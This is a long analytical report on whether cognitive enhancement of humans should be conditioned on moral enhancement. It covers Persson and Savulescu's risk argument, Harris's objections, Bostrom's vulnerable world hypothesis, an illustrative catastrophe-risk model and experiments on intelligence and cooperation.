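# Should cognitive enhancement of humans be conditioned on altering their motivations?

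## What the proposal says and the terms it uses

Cognitive enhancement means raising a person's memory, attention, reasoning or similar abilities above the level they would otherwise have. If a company developed a safe pill that made people much more intelligent, should it sell the pill to whoever wants it, or should buyers also have to accept a change in their motives? Some philosophers think that greater intelligence without better motives would put everyone at risk. The best known of them, Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, argue in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that science is giving more and more people the means to wipe out life on Earth, and that cognitive enhancement would speed science up. They conclude that people urgently need to become morally better, by biological means if necessary. They use the term "Ultimate Harm" for the worst outcome, in which worthwhile life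 on Earth becomes impossible forever. In this report, "the condition" means any requirement that cognitive enhancement go ahead only with a change or check of motives.

The imaginary pill is one form of enhancement. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2023), Gordon and Ragonese point out that the term can cover education and even caffeine. The dispute is mostly about stronger measures that go beyond repairing a dysfunction, such as brain–computer interfaces and drugs that sharpen focus and memory.

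Moral enhancement is any change that one can expect to give a person morally better motives or conduct, whether it comes from a drug or a good teacher. Moral bioenhancement is moral enhancement by drugs, brain stimulation, genetic change or other biomedical means. In *Moral enhancement*, an entry for the Routledge Encyclopaedia of Philosophy, Forsberg and Douglas describe each such intervention by its target, its metric and its means. For a drug that calms a violent man so that he commits fewer assaults, the target is his tendency to violence, the metric is how often he does something impermissible, and the means is the drug. They also separate the questions of whether to develop such a drug, whether to take it oneself and whether to impose it on others, and a person could easily support developing it but oppose imposing it.

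### Knowing, wanting and doing

People fail morally in several ways, and it matters which one a treatment is meant to fix. One person does not know that she ought to help. Another knows but doesn't care. A third knows and wants to help, but still doesn't do it. Philosophers call this third failing weakness of will, or akrasia, which means not doing what one judges to be right. In *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Carter and Gordon trace the second case to Hume, who held that knowledge does not move anyone without a suitable desire, and the third to Aristotle, who held that a person can have both the knowledge and the desire and still fail to act. A pill that raises intelligence might well help the first person, but whether it would help the other two is one of the main points in dispute.

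Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, distinguish moral enhancement from improvements in a person's ability to help others. They use the example of saving someone from drowning. Swimming lessons make a rescue more likely to succeed, and so do glasses that let the rescuer read the instructions on the equipment, but neither makes the rescuer a morally better person. In their view, moral enhancement has to strengthen the disposition to decide and try to do what one thinks one ought to do, and to do it for its own sake. A man who behaves well only because he fears prison has therefore not improved morally.

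Sparrow (2013), in *Better living through chemistry*, reaches a similar view by considering conduct. A sedative gas can stop an attacker mid-assault, but hardly anyone would say it had morally enhanced him. Sparrow thinks moral bioenhancement must at least improve motives. Forsberg and Douglas's definition is looser, since they accept patterns of conduct as a target. The condition depends on motives more than their definition suggests, because a much more intelligent person will meet situations that nobody foresaw, and good behaviour in familiar ones is little reassurance if it rests on fear or habit.

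In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of their book *Unfit for the Future*, Persson and Savulescu (2012) distinguish improvement in moral doctrine from improvement in how people act and react. Doctrine has advanced. Most people now accept that race and sex are morally irrelevant, and punishments have become less barbarous. Getting people to live by the doctrine is much slower, and every generation has to start again. Technical knowledge, by contrast, is built into machines that a newcomer can learn to use after brief training. Persson and Savulescu hope that drugs or genetic engineering could speed up the change in how people act and react.

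Stronger motivation could make a person worse if her moral beliefs are wrong. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, reports the objection that fanatics and terrorists often believe firmly that they are doing their duty. Persson and Savulescu accept that people also need moral reasoning to work out what they really ought to do, and that the biomedical part then makes them more likely to try. Their long-standing critic John Harris, a philosopher at the University of Manchester, objects that this answer came late. Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, says that their original paper did not highlight the difference between improving morality and making people more motivated to be moral.

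### Which motives would change

The condition needs some account of what a better motive is. Douglas (2008), in *Moral Enhancement*, offers one that tries to be as neutral as possible. On this account, a person morally enhances herself when she changes herself in a way that can reasonably be expected to leave her with better motives overall than she would have had without the change. Douglas defines motives as the mental or neural states and processes that cause a person to act unless other motives prevent it.

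Douglas compares whole sets of motives, so one motive may get worse as long as the set gets better. He asks what one can reasonably expect, so we can classify a pill before anyone takes it, and a pill that fails to improve a particular person's motives may still have been a moral enhancement. He leaves the method open, so honest self-examination counts as much as a drug does. He does not claim that behaviour or character will improve.

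Philosophers disagree about which motives are good. Some prize correct reasoning and others prize sympathy. Douglas avoids this disagreement by looking for emotions to remove, which he calls counter-moral emotions. These are either plainly bad motives in themselves or liable to interfere with every motive that a plausible theory counts as good. He gives two examples.

Aversion to certain racial groups is a bad motive on any reasonable view. It can also bias a person who is trying to weigh competing claims fairly, and it can limit her sympathy for members of the group. Impulsive violent aggression is not as clearly bad. Douglas allows that it may be what a bystander needs when one person attacks another in the street. But it is a bad response to a mild provocation, and it can prevent a person from reasoning or feeling sympathy.

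Douglas firmly claims only that feeling some emotions less, in some circumstances, would be a moral enhancement. He limits the claim because a judge and a parent need different motives, and someone already overwhelmed by sympathy would not improve by feeling more of it. He then imagines a man called Smith who can take a pill that would enhance him in this way. The pill has no side effects, and Smith chooses freely and for the best possible reasons. Douglas argues that taking it would probably be permissible, which is much weaker than the condition. He does not argue that Smith has a duty to take the pill, or consider whether anyone may withhold some other benefit from him if he declines.

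Persson and Savulescu want to strengthen two dispositions, altruism and a sense of justice, whereas Douglas wants to reduce certain motives. They define altruism as empathy, the capacity to imagine what it is like to be someone else, combined with a concern that things go well for that person for her own sake. Empathy without this concern is not enough. Psychopaths, for example, may be skilful manipulators because they can imagine other people's experiences so well.

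In its basic form, the sense of justice is a readiness to give like for like. Carter and Gordon's summary of the view includes gratitude for favours, anger at harms, guilt at having wronged someone and forgiveness for those who are sorry. Persson and Savulescu think that morality needs this disposition as well as altruism, because maximising total well-being might leave some people far worse off than others. They leave the question of whether justice is about desert, rights or equality to moral reasoning.

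They count weakening greed or wrath, or strengthening courage, as moral bioenhancement only in a wider sense, because these traits are not themselves forms of concern for how others fare. Douglas's pill against aggression would presumably fall under the wider sense too.

### Four readings of the condition

Writers on this subject agree more readily that motives matter than they do about what this should mean for the intelligence pill. They use the same slogan for at least four different requirements.

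| Reading | What it requires | What happens to the intelligence pill |
|---|---|---|
| Research first | Scientists perfect moral enhancement before cognitive enhancement goes ahead | Nobody gets it yet |
| Parallel development | Work on both goes forward together, with a real share of the effort going to moral enhancement | It can go ahead while the work on motives continues |
| Entry requirement | Each person who wants cognitive enhancement accepts moral enhancement as well | A buyer takes both pills or neither |
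| Universal enhancement | Everyone undergoes moral enhancement | People who never wanted the pill have to change too |

Research first and parallel development are instructions to funders and regulators. An entry requirement binds the buyer, and universal enhancement binds everybody.

Persson and Savulescu hold the parallel reading, though others have understandably read them differently. Carter and Gordon quote the pair's 2008 paper as giving reason "not to support cognitive enhancement in the foreseeable future", and also as asking that research into moral enhancement accompany it. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, Harris (2011) took Persson and Savulescu to want cognitive enhancement put on hold until moral enhancement is perfect, available to all and compulsory. That position would combine research first with universal enhancement, and few people would accept it.

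In their 2011 reply, Persson and Savulescu deny it. They had said that faster science is worse in one respect, but expressly left open whether the good outweighs the bad. They add that a halt would defeat their own purpose, since finding a moral bioenhancement in time may require the kind of science that cognitive enhancement would speed up. They ask, "Why can't we have both?" and propose that some of the accelerated research go towards improving people's motives.

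This settles what Persson and Savulescu recommend, but the critics have a point about what their premises support. Gordon and Ragonese argue that if cognitive enhancement is unacceptably risky without moral enhancement, and moral enhancement is a long way off, then a long delay follows even if nobody asks for one. This objection is harder to dismiss because, in their 2011 reply, Persson and Savulescu also mention a stronger claim from another paper. They speculate there that technological development has been for the worse, all things considered, since it first put Ultimate Harm within reach about half a century earlier, and that this remains true for as long as people cannot handle such means responsibly.

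Persson and Savulescu go beyond parallel research when they discuss how a moral bioenhancement should be used once one exists. They think people would have a duty to apply safe and effective means to themselves, and they do not rule out imposing them without consent, above all on children. They still call their proposal cautious, because the science is in its infancy and may come to nothing, and they claim only that the need is great enough to make it worth exploring. Their position leans towards enhancing everyone, largely regardless of who buys the intelligence pill. *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (2020) summarises their aim as narrowing a gap between humanity's collective cognitive abilities and its collective moral ones, which include the motives of people who never take the pill. The strict entry requirement, under which each member of the public who wants cognitive enhancement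 must first accept moral enhancement, is Gordon and Ragonese's own proposal.

### The debate since 2008

The debate began with two articles in a 2008 special issue of the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, one by Douglas and one by Persson and Savulescu on the perils of cognitive enhancement. It grew quickly, and a review by Specker, Focquaert and colleagues (2014), *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, included 85 publications from a search of the literature up to April 2014.

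Harris's article and the reply to it both date from 2011. In 2012, Persson and Savulescu published *Unfit for the Future* and an article on the God Machine, an imaginary device that steps in only when someone is about to do grave wrong. Harris answered in a book, *How to be Good* (2016), where he again defended the "freedom to fall", his phrase from Milton for the freedom to choose wrongly, which he thinks virtue requires. Persson and Savulescu replied to the book in July 2016 with *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, and Harris's *Moral Blindness* followed eleven days later. In 2022, Kudlek found virtually no consensus about any aspect of the subject.

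### Enhanced researchers and emulated brains

Most of this literature is about the general public, or a malicious few within it. The same question applies to much smaller groups whose abilities might matter more. An aligned superintelligence would be an AI far more capable than any human, with aims compatible with human welfare. Nobody knows how to reliably build one. One proposal, called human intelligence amplification, is to greatly raise some people's intelligence so that they can work out how. The people who succeeded would have great influence over the AI's aims, so their motives would matter at least as much as their ability.

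Whole brain emulation means running a detailed copy of a particular brain as software. An emulated person could in principle think faster than the original and exist in many copies, which would be extreme cognitive enhancement. Whoever controlled the software might also be able to edit that person's motives directly. This might make it easier to require changed motives as a condition of enhancement than it is for people with bodies. Whoever did the editing would also need good motives.

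## The argument that smarter people raise the risk of catastrophe

Persson and Savulescu summed up their argument about risk in five claims.

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good. This is true only if people have more chances to destroy than to rescue, or need less skill and help to do it.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single individuals become able to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up the advance. This requires new discoveries to make weapons cheaper or simpler, and more intelligent people to make those discoveries sooner.
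3. In a huge population there will always be a few people immoral enough to use such weapons, unless humanity becomes much better morally. This requires that nothing else, such as the police or a locked laboratory, keeps the weapons away from all of them.
4. Moral enhancement on that scale is not possible now and probably will not be possible soon. This is a factual claim, which one very good drug could overturn.
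5. So scientific progress is in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement makes it worse still, until effective moral enhancement arrives. This follows from the rest, but only as one point against cognitive enhancement.

### Whether harming is easier than benefiting

Harris mostly disputed the claim that harming is easier than helping, which he called "manifestly absurd". Persson and Savulescu answer that most of their readers could get into a car today and kill several people by driving into a crowd. Very few will have a chance today to save that many, because a rescuer has to come across a group of people in mortal danger and be able to remove the danger. Harris had pointed to a man named Schuringa, who averted a terrorist attack. Persson and Savulescu agree that such rescues happen, and that a rescuer can save as many people as an attacker would have killed, but they argue that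 chances to do so arise less often than chances to kill.

Charity looks like a better counterexample. Persson and Savulescu accept that most people in rich countries could fairly easily save about 1,350 lives over a lifetime by giving to the most cost-effective aid agencies. They reply that the donor relies on special circumstances, namely enormous global inequality and agencies that many other people have built. A fair comparison, they say, would include equally efficient agencies for killing, and no laws or security measures to hold anyone back. This is reasonable, but it concedes that institutions can make it easy to do great good and difficult to do great harm.

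Harris's other main example is vaccination, since permanent protection against smallpox should save at least as many lives as the disease used to take. Persson and Savulescu reply that the World Health Organization's eradication programme took ten years, from 1967 to 1977, and had to cover every country, including the worst governed. Smallpox killed 300 million people during the twentieth century, so they generously credit the programme with saving that many lives. They think a coordinated release of the virus at major airports could kill as many people much sooner. Spreading the disease also takes less knowledge, since English settlers did it with infected blankets, while developing a vaccine took sophisticated research. Even if protecting people from smallpox were as easy as infecting them, an attacker could choose another weapon that nobody knows how to block.

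They also give a more general reason. A human life depends on a great many conditions, and removing any one of them ends it, much as removing a single card brings down a house of cards. They infer that a killer deprives someone of her whole future, while a rescuer supplies only one of the many conditions for that future and can claim credit for only part of it.

Persson and Savulescu's inference about credit is weaker than the rest of their argument. They define a benefit as making someone better off than she would have been without the act. By that definition, if a surgeon saves a woman who then lives forty good years, she gains those forty years, which are what a killer would have taken from her. The house of cards example explains why destroying something takes less work than building it, but it doesn't show that a successful rescue does less good than a killing does harm.

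The asymmetry is clearest in the case of Ultimate Harm, which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever. A single act, such as a superpower's all-out use of its nuclear weapons, might cause it, but no act could ensure that worthwhile life goes on forever. Harris objects that if a madman is about to set off a doomsday machine, someone can save the world just as quickly by killing him. Persson and Savulescu reply that killing him would keep the world safe only until another threat arose, such as another madman or an asteroid.

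The risk argument requires only that a few people can cause a catastrophe that everyone else can neither prevent in time nor repair afterwards. This is a much weaker premise than their general claim about harms and benefits.

Harris also points out that incompetent or stupid people with access to terrible weapons are dangerous too. Persson and Savulescu agree, and say they discussed negligence in their original paper. They claim that moral enhancement is necessary to remove the danger, not that it is sufficient. But greater intelligence might well make accidents rarer. If most of the danger comes from blunders, the intelligence pill could reduce the total risk even though it makes malicious people more capable.

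### A simple model of the risk

The risk of a global catastrophe depends on how many people are able to cause one and on their motives. Suppose that N people have that ability, and that each independently has the same small chance p of using it in a given year. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^N, which is very close to exp(−Np) when p is small, so the yearly risk is about 1 − exp(−Np).

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, the physician Sotos (2021) uses the same assumptions to estimate how long a civilisation will last. If 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, civilisation has an even chance of lasting 231 years. With 30,000 such biologists, the figure falls to 23 years.

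The numbers in the table below are illustrative, because nobody has measured p. They start with one million capable people, in line with Persson and Savulescu's guess that "perhaps millions" will acquire the power to destroy life on Earth this century. The starting value of p is one in ten million, a tenth of the figure Sotos uses and thinks is probably too low. Np is the expected number of catastrophes per year if one catastrophe did not prevent another.

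| Situation | Np | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million capable people | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 10 million capable people | 1 | 63% |
| 10 million, and moral enhancement cuts everyone's chance by 90% | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| The same, but 10% refuse and are typical | 0.19 | 17% |
| The same, but the refusers carry half the danger | 0.55 | 42% |
| 10 million, and only the 1 million who took the intelligence pill accept moral enhancement | 0.91 | 60% |

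A world with a yearly risk of 9.5% would have had less than a 1% chance of surviving the past fifty years, so the table describes a future that Persson and Savulescu fear, not the recent past. In that future, a tenfold rise in the number of capable people takes the risk from serious to almost unsurvivable, and moral enhancement has to cut p tenfold just to return the risk to its original level. If the number keeps growing, a single improvement in motives will not be enough.

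If one person in ten refuses treatment and the refusers are typical, they contribute 0.1 to Np and everyone else contributes 0.09, so the refusers account for more than half of the remaining danger. But refusers may well be more dangerous than average, because someone who wants to cause a catastrophe has an obvious reason to turn down a treatment that would remove that desire. If the refusers carried half the danger before treatment, the yearly risk is 42% even after nine people in ten accept. The model can easily include such differences because, as Sotos shows, a person who is three times as dangerous as usual counts as three people, as long as nobody's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe is much above one in ten.

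Accidents have the same effect as refusals. If everyone accepts the treatment but half the danger comes from mistakes that better motives don't prevent, the risk is again 42%.

The last row of the table concerns who becomes dangerous. An intelligence pill could enable the buyer to build a weapon, or to make a discovery that lets other people build one. Persson and Savulescu worry mostly about faster science, and so largely about other people. Requiring buyers to undergo moral enhancement does very little to reduce the risk from those people. If a tenth of the people able to build a weapon had taken the pill, changing the buyers' motives would lower the yearly risk only from 63% to 60%.

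The model treats each person's chance of causing a catastrophe as independent, although real people recruit and imitate one another. It also leaves out the fact that some catastrophes would take a large team, which has more ways to fail or give itself away. Its most important omission is that intelligence also improves defence. In the model, p combines the chance that a person tries to cause a catastrophe with the chance that the attempt succeeds. More intelligent scientists and officials might lower the chance of success by spotting an outbreak earlier or producing a vaccine faster. If better defences stopped nine attempts in ten, they would cut the risk from 63% to 9.5%, just as universal moral enhancement would, and they would also work against people who had refused treatment.

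### Bostrom's verdict on changing preferences

The philosopher Nick Bostrom accepts much of this account of the danger but expects less from better motives. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom 2019) considers the possibility that some level of technology will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless governments acquire extraordinary powers to prevent it. Bostrom regards this hypothesis as an open question. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This threshold is far short of Ultimate Harm.

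Bostrom's main example is a world in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Very few people would want to destroy a city, but he thinks any randomly chosen person has a small chance of wanting to, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity. He calls the people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". If one person in a million belongs to this group, it has about 8,000 members in a world of eight billion. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo provide some historical support. Both sought nuclear and biological weapons, and Bostrom thinks they would probably have used them.

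He considers changing people's preferences, as moral enhancement would, but concludes that for dangers of this kind it "does not look promising" without extremely effective methods. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%.

This seems to conflict with the simple model, in which halving everyone's p almost halves the yearly risk, from 9.5% to 4.9%. The results differ because the model gives N and p definite values and assumes that one person is enough to cause a catastrophe, while Bostrom assumes that nobody knows, to within several powers of ten, how many destructive people it would take. A new weapon might let an average person kill a million people, or a billion, or everyone. Halving the number of destructive people helps only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one.

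His figure is roughly what we would get if the number needed could lie anywhere in a range of four powers of ten, with each power equally likely. Halving a number lowers it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, and 0.3 out of four is about 8%. By the same reasoning, a treatment that removed 90% of the apocalyptic residual would lower it by one power of ten and eliminate about a quarter of the risk. That reduction is worthwhile, but much smaller than the fall from 63% to 9.5% in the table.

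The two calculations agree when there are many destructive people. If Np were 10, a catastrophe within the year would be almost certain, and halving everyone's p would still leave the risk above 99%. By either calculation, moral enhancement of the general public has to be very powerful and reach nearly everyone to give much direct protection.

Bostrom is more hopeful about small groups. A new weapon might at first require special equipment and training, so only the staff of certain laboratories could make it. Screening applicants to those laboratories more closely could then noticeably reduce the risk for a few years and allow time for other measures. Likewise, if only a handful of states can start a devastating war, a more peaceful attitude in even a few of them could help a great deal. A requirement about motives therefore makes more sense for a small team of enhanced researchers than for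 everyone who buys an enhancement pill.

In a note that cites Persson and Savulescu, Bostrom also suggests an indirect benefit. If many people became slightly more benevolent, societies might cooperate better and support stronger institutions against catastrophe. This may be the better argument for moral enhancement, since it depends on the many people who would accept treatment and does not require treating the most dangerous few, who would refuse.

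Bostrom discusses two general solutions, which are constant surveillance good enough to catch anyone preparing mass destruction and effective global government. He says almost nothing about their drawbacks, which he takes to be well known. He also recommends developing protective technologies before the destructive ones they guard against. For enhancement, that would mean assigning the first very intelligent researchers to problems such as disease surveillance and keeping them away from weapons research.

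Politics may also affect the number of dangerous people. The astronomer Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, replies to Bostrom that the membership of the apocalyptic residual is not fixed. He thinks totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant share of its members, and that deradicalisation and resistance to totalitarianism could shrink it without changing human nature. His leading case is a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, a scientist who turns against humanity after Red Guards beat her father to death, so the size of the effect is unknown. Still, if he is even partly right, ordinary politics can lower p, and Persson and Savulescu's claim that only extensive moral enhancement will suffice is too strong.

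### What delay would cost

Waiting seems prudent if cognitive enhancement is dangerous until people's motives improve, but Harris objects that waiting also harms people. Gordon and Ragonese quote him on the "day-by-day accumulation of premature death and suffering" from diseases that more capable researchers might have learned to cure.

Persson and Savulescu argued that the benefits are not worth the danger. They compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of winning a little, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. The ethicist Fenton replies in *The perils of failing to enhance* that the winnings are small only for people whose lives are already very good. Many others live with disease, disability or failed harvests, and they could gain a great deal.

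This would not persuade someone who thinks that no improvement in the quality of life could justify a higher risk of extinction. Fenton also replies to this objection, arguing that failing to enhance people could itself endanger humanity. Her example is climate change, which better scientists and economists might solve before it becomes irreversible. Whether climate change threatens human survival is debatable, but the same reasoning applies to epidemics and asteroids, and Persson and Savulescu themselves say that faster science would protect people better against those. If enhancing people and not enhancing them both carry a risk of extinction, putting survival first doesn't settle which to choose.

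Delaying cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement is available could also delay moral enhancement, as Fenton argues and Persson and Savulescu accept. Moral enhancement depends on discoveries that would come sooner with cognitive enhancement. Gordon and Ragonese call this problem a "spinning wheel of delays". People would have to accept some of the danger of cognitive enhancement to get the treatment that is supposed to protect them from it. Gordon and Ragonese propose starting with the researchers who work on moral enhancement and enhancing them first.

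Persson and Savulescu reply that research on cognitive and moral enhancement can go ahead together. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't establish that going ahead is safer than waiting, because more people may become dangerous before moral enhancement arrives. The total danger depends on the yearly danger multiplied by the number of years until then. Cognitive enhancement therefore reduces this total danger if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it raises the yearly danger.

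Suppose, again for illustration, that moral enhancement is twenty years away and that Np is 0.1. The chance of a catastrophe before it arrives is 86%. If cognitive enhancement halves the wait, the chance falls to 78% with Np at 0.15 but rises to 95% with Np at 0.3. Whether parallel research reduces the risk therefore depends on how the extra intelligence is used, and the odds are better if a large share goes to moral enhancement and defence. The case for parallel research also assumes that moral enhancement will eventually work. If it never does, people will have accepted the extra danger only for the other benefits of faster science.

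### The same asymmetry as an argument for intelligence

The claim that harming is easier than helping can also support the opposite conclusion. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, argues for human intelligence amplification partly on this ground. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, he says, but a surgeon has to know where and how to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, making a pile of nuclear material melt down is much easier than safely getting usable energy from it. He concludes that extra brainpower will help people achieve good outcomes more than bad ones, because good outcomes require more understanding and more ideas.

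He adds that people get only one attempt at many important goods. If the first very powerful AI kills everyone, nobody can learn from the mistake, so its makers need to understand the problem in advance. People who merely want to have a large effect, and don't mind if it is a bad one, can usually rely on trial and error instead of working things out beforehand.

Persson and Savulescu's own examples tend to support him here. It does not take cleverness to drive into a crowd or, as the settlers did, to hand out infected blankets. More intelligence will hardly increase destruction that takes so little thought, and it may considerably increase the supply of vaccines. But some weapons, such as a new pathogen, still depend on difficult ideas. A lack of ability may be all that stops some malicious people from making one, and a pill could give them that ability.

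Much of this disagreement depends on how many people want to cause a catastrophe and fail only because they are not intelligent enough. The history of groups that tried and failed would be useful evidence. If they failed mostly because their science was poor, that would support Persson and Savulescu. It would support Benson-Tilsen if they mostly lacked materials or money, or the police caught them in time, since greater intelligence would then have made less difference.

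Enhanced scientists might discover dangerous ideas that people without their abilities could then use. The physicist Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group with an ordinary education could follow to do catastrophic damage. A defence may have to reach everyone before it works, as the smallpox programme did, so a dangerous idea could take effect first even if enhanced scientists had ten protective ideas for every dangerous one. Defenders would also have to stop every attempt by an attacker who can try repeatedly.

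Benson-Tilsen's argument is therefore strongest where defences are quick to build and dangerous knowledge is easy to contain, and Persson and Savulescu's is strongest where one published discovery is enough to cause a catastrophe. The risk also depends on who has access to the enhancement. Benson-Tilsen thinks wide access will make the decent majority better at restraining the rest, but he grants that a minority with exclusive access could use the enhancement to escape restraint.

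Artificial intelligence may make many people more dangerous without changing their brains. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that advanced AI may increase the destructive capacity of the general population, and that a reckless person can do as much damage as a malicious one. Nielsen expects superintelligent AI to bring recipes for ruin closer, while Sotos thinks the more immediate danger is a malevolent person using specialised biology software. These are forecasts and arguments, and none measures how many people AI has already made capable of causing a catastrophe. But if AI is what raises N, the number of dangerous people will grow whether or not anyone sells an intelligence pill, and a condition on the pill's buyers will not apply to most of them.

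## Whether greater intelligence improves motives by itself

If cognitive enhancement also made people kinder and fairer, there would be no point in requiring them to alter their motivations as well. Harris thinks something close to this is true. Carter and Gordon quote his remark that moral enhancement "must, in a large part, consist of cognitive enhancement".

### Prejudice and false beliefs

Harris's main example is racism. Racists hold false beliefs about other people, and evidence, argument and education can correct false beliefs. He therefore expects these methods to defeat racism without any biological treatment. He thinks they have already greatly reduced it, since only a minority of the world's population is still virulently racist.

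The example rests on a view about what morality is. Pavarini, McKeown and Singh (2018), in *Smarter Than Thou, Holier Than Thou*, quote Harris as saying that anyone who claims to act morally must be able to defend the act with reasons, and that "I just felt like it" would never be enough. If acting morally means working out what is best all things considered, better reasoning should make people better at it. Stronger sympathy could even get in the way, for example when someone has to hurt an attacker to protect a third person.

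Persson and Savulescu agree that correcting beliefs helps against racism, but they think that xenophobic reactions can outlast the beliefs. They suspect that anti-racism is often a façade over hostility that breaks out when, for example, resources become scarce, and they cite the violence in the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s. These cases show that ethnic hatred can still erupt, but not that the killers had given up their false beliefs. If propaganda had persuaded the killers of lies about their neighbours, the cases would support Harris.

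Persson and Savulescu's argument from weakness of will is stronger. Harris himself says that people are "lamentably bad" at doing what they know they should, and they don't see how cognitive enhancement could help someone who already knows what is right. Such a person needs a motive strong enough to overpower selfishness and favouritism. They think this may be why people have improved so little morally since Confucius, Buddha and Socrates, despite all the moral education. They also cite paedophilia, where hormonal treatment can reduce the sex drive and so the risk of offences against children, and say that no cognitive enhancement works as well. That example shows that a drug can weaken a dangerous desire, but not that one can make people more altruistic.

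A Swedish school reform lengthened primary school and put more emphasis on civic education, aiming to produce generous and tolerant citizens. Municipalities introduced it at different times, so researchers could compare people who went through the old and new systems. According to Riksbankens Jubileumsfond's *Altruism, bequests and charitable giving*, the new schools did no better than the old ones at producing such citizens. One reform cannot refute Harris, since the old schools may already have taught most of what a school can teach about generosity, but the result is some evidence that more lessons would add little.

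Harris's argument works best for people who do wrong because they are mistaken. It removes the need for the condition only if greater intelligence also helps people who don't care, or who care but fail to act. Persson and Savulescu accept that this is partly a question of fact. They say it would be "all well and good" if cognitive means turned out to be enough.

### Whether the two enhancements can be separated

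Carter and Gordon object instead that the condition relies on a distinction between cognitive and moral enhancement that doesn't hold up. They define each kind of enhancement by its aim. Cognitive enhancement aims at cognitive flourishing, which they argue takes more than knowing a lot of facts. They imagine a man called Derek who memorises sports statistics until his relationships suffer and he can no longer make sensible everyday decisions. He knows more facts than most people but lacks practical wisdom, which is knowing how to live well. Another of their characters, Matilda, accepts a columnist's long list of advice for living well without asking why any of it is true. She lacks theoretical wisdom, which is a deep understanding of what matters.

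They argue that wisdom is a moral good as well as a cognitive one. People who don't know how to live well won't do so, and most writers on the subject think nobody can be both wise and wicked. Anyone who tries to improve a person's cognition in the full sense is therefore also trying to improve her morally.

They make the same argument in the other direction. Many philosophers think that the emotions in Persson and Savulescu's sense of justice, such as gratitude, anger and guilt, are at least partly judgements. Martha Nussbaum, for instance, holds that to be angry with someone is to judge that he has wronged you. If she is right, improving people's moral emotions means improving their judgement, and moral enhancement without cognitive enhancement makes no sense.

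If Carter and Gordon are right, the condition is unnecessary for any enhancement that makes people wiser, and regulators will struggle to apply it to anything else. They suggest dropping the labels "cognitive" and "moral" and examining each treatment separately. A regulator would ask how well the treatment improves its target trait, what else it changes, whether people are likely to treat one another better or worse, and whether it makes destructive technology more likely. Regulators would still be checking motives, but they would assess each treatment rather than each buyer.

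Carter and Gordon's argument is weaker when applied to the intelligence pill itself. They expressly deny that cognitive enhancement is sufficient for moral enhancement, and a company could sell a pill that improves memory and reasoning without aiming at wisdom. If wisdom excludes wickedness by definition, a malicious chemist who becomes a much better chemist has not become wise, and he is more dangerous. The theory of emotions also has a problem, which Carter and Gordon mention in a note. Some emotions persist when a person knows that the matching judgement is false, as when someone is afraid of flying but believes that it is safe. The xenophobia that worries Persson and Savulescu would be an emotion of this kind.

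Pavarini and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from psychology. They argue that improving an apparently neutral ability such as attention span can improve moral behaviour, and that dealing with other people in turn sharpens cognitive skills. For example, a listener whose mind wanders may never notice that her friend is in trouble, so she has no occasion to feel empathy. If she does notice and feels sympathy, she may still need impulse control to hold back an irritated reply.

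Cognitive drugs may also affect motivation directly. Pavarini and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which healthy people who took modafinil, a drug that promotes wakefulness, seemed more motivated to do the tasks than people who took a placebo. They caution that researchers still dispute whether such drugs enhance anything. Being keener on a task also doesn't mean caring more about other people, and a fraudster could make good use of a longer attention span and better impulse control. Because the abilities are so closely connected, we should expect an effective cognitive enhancement to change how people behave, but not necessarily for the better. That is a reason to monitor people's behaviour after treatment, whether or not they also take a moral enhancer.

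### Cooperation in repeated games

In *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (2016; journal version 2019), Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos tested how intelligence affects cooperation. They recruited 792 people, mostly University of Warwick students, for several versions of the experiment. In the main version, participants took an abstract reasoning test and returned two days later to play games for money. The researchers put the higher and lower scorers in separate groups without telling them why.

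Pairs of players then played a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperated in a round, each got 48 points, and if both defected, each got 25. If only one defected, the defector got 50 and the cooperator got 12. After each round there was a 75% chance of another with the same partner, so a game lasted four rounds on average. When a game ended, players moved on to new partners.

The high-scoring and low-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. With experience, the rate rose to 80–90% in the high-scoring groups but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring groups. Much of the gap came from lower scorers who defected immediately after a round of mutual cooperation, giving up a profitable arrangement for two extra points. Proto and colleagues compare this to goal neglect, in which a person can state a rule but fails to follow it. Earlier research found goal neglect more often in people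 with lower intelligence.

This result is awkward for Persson and Savulescu, because goal neglect looks a lot like weakness of will. A more intelligent person may be better at sticking to her decisions, but that would help her carry out a bad plan just as much as a good one.

The players' behaviour also suggests that the more intelligent ones were not simply kinder. In another version, where the chance of a further round was only 50%, both groups cooperated little, except in one session, and the gap between them mostly disappeared.

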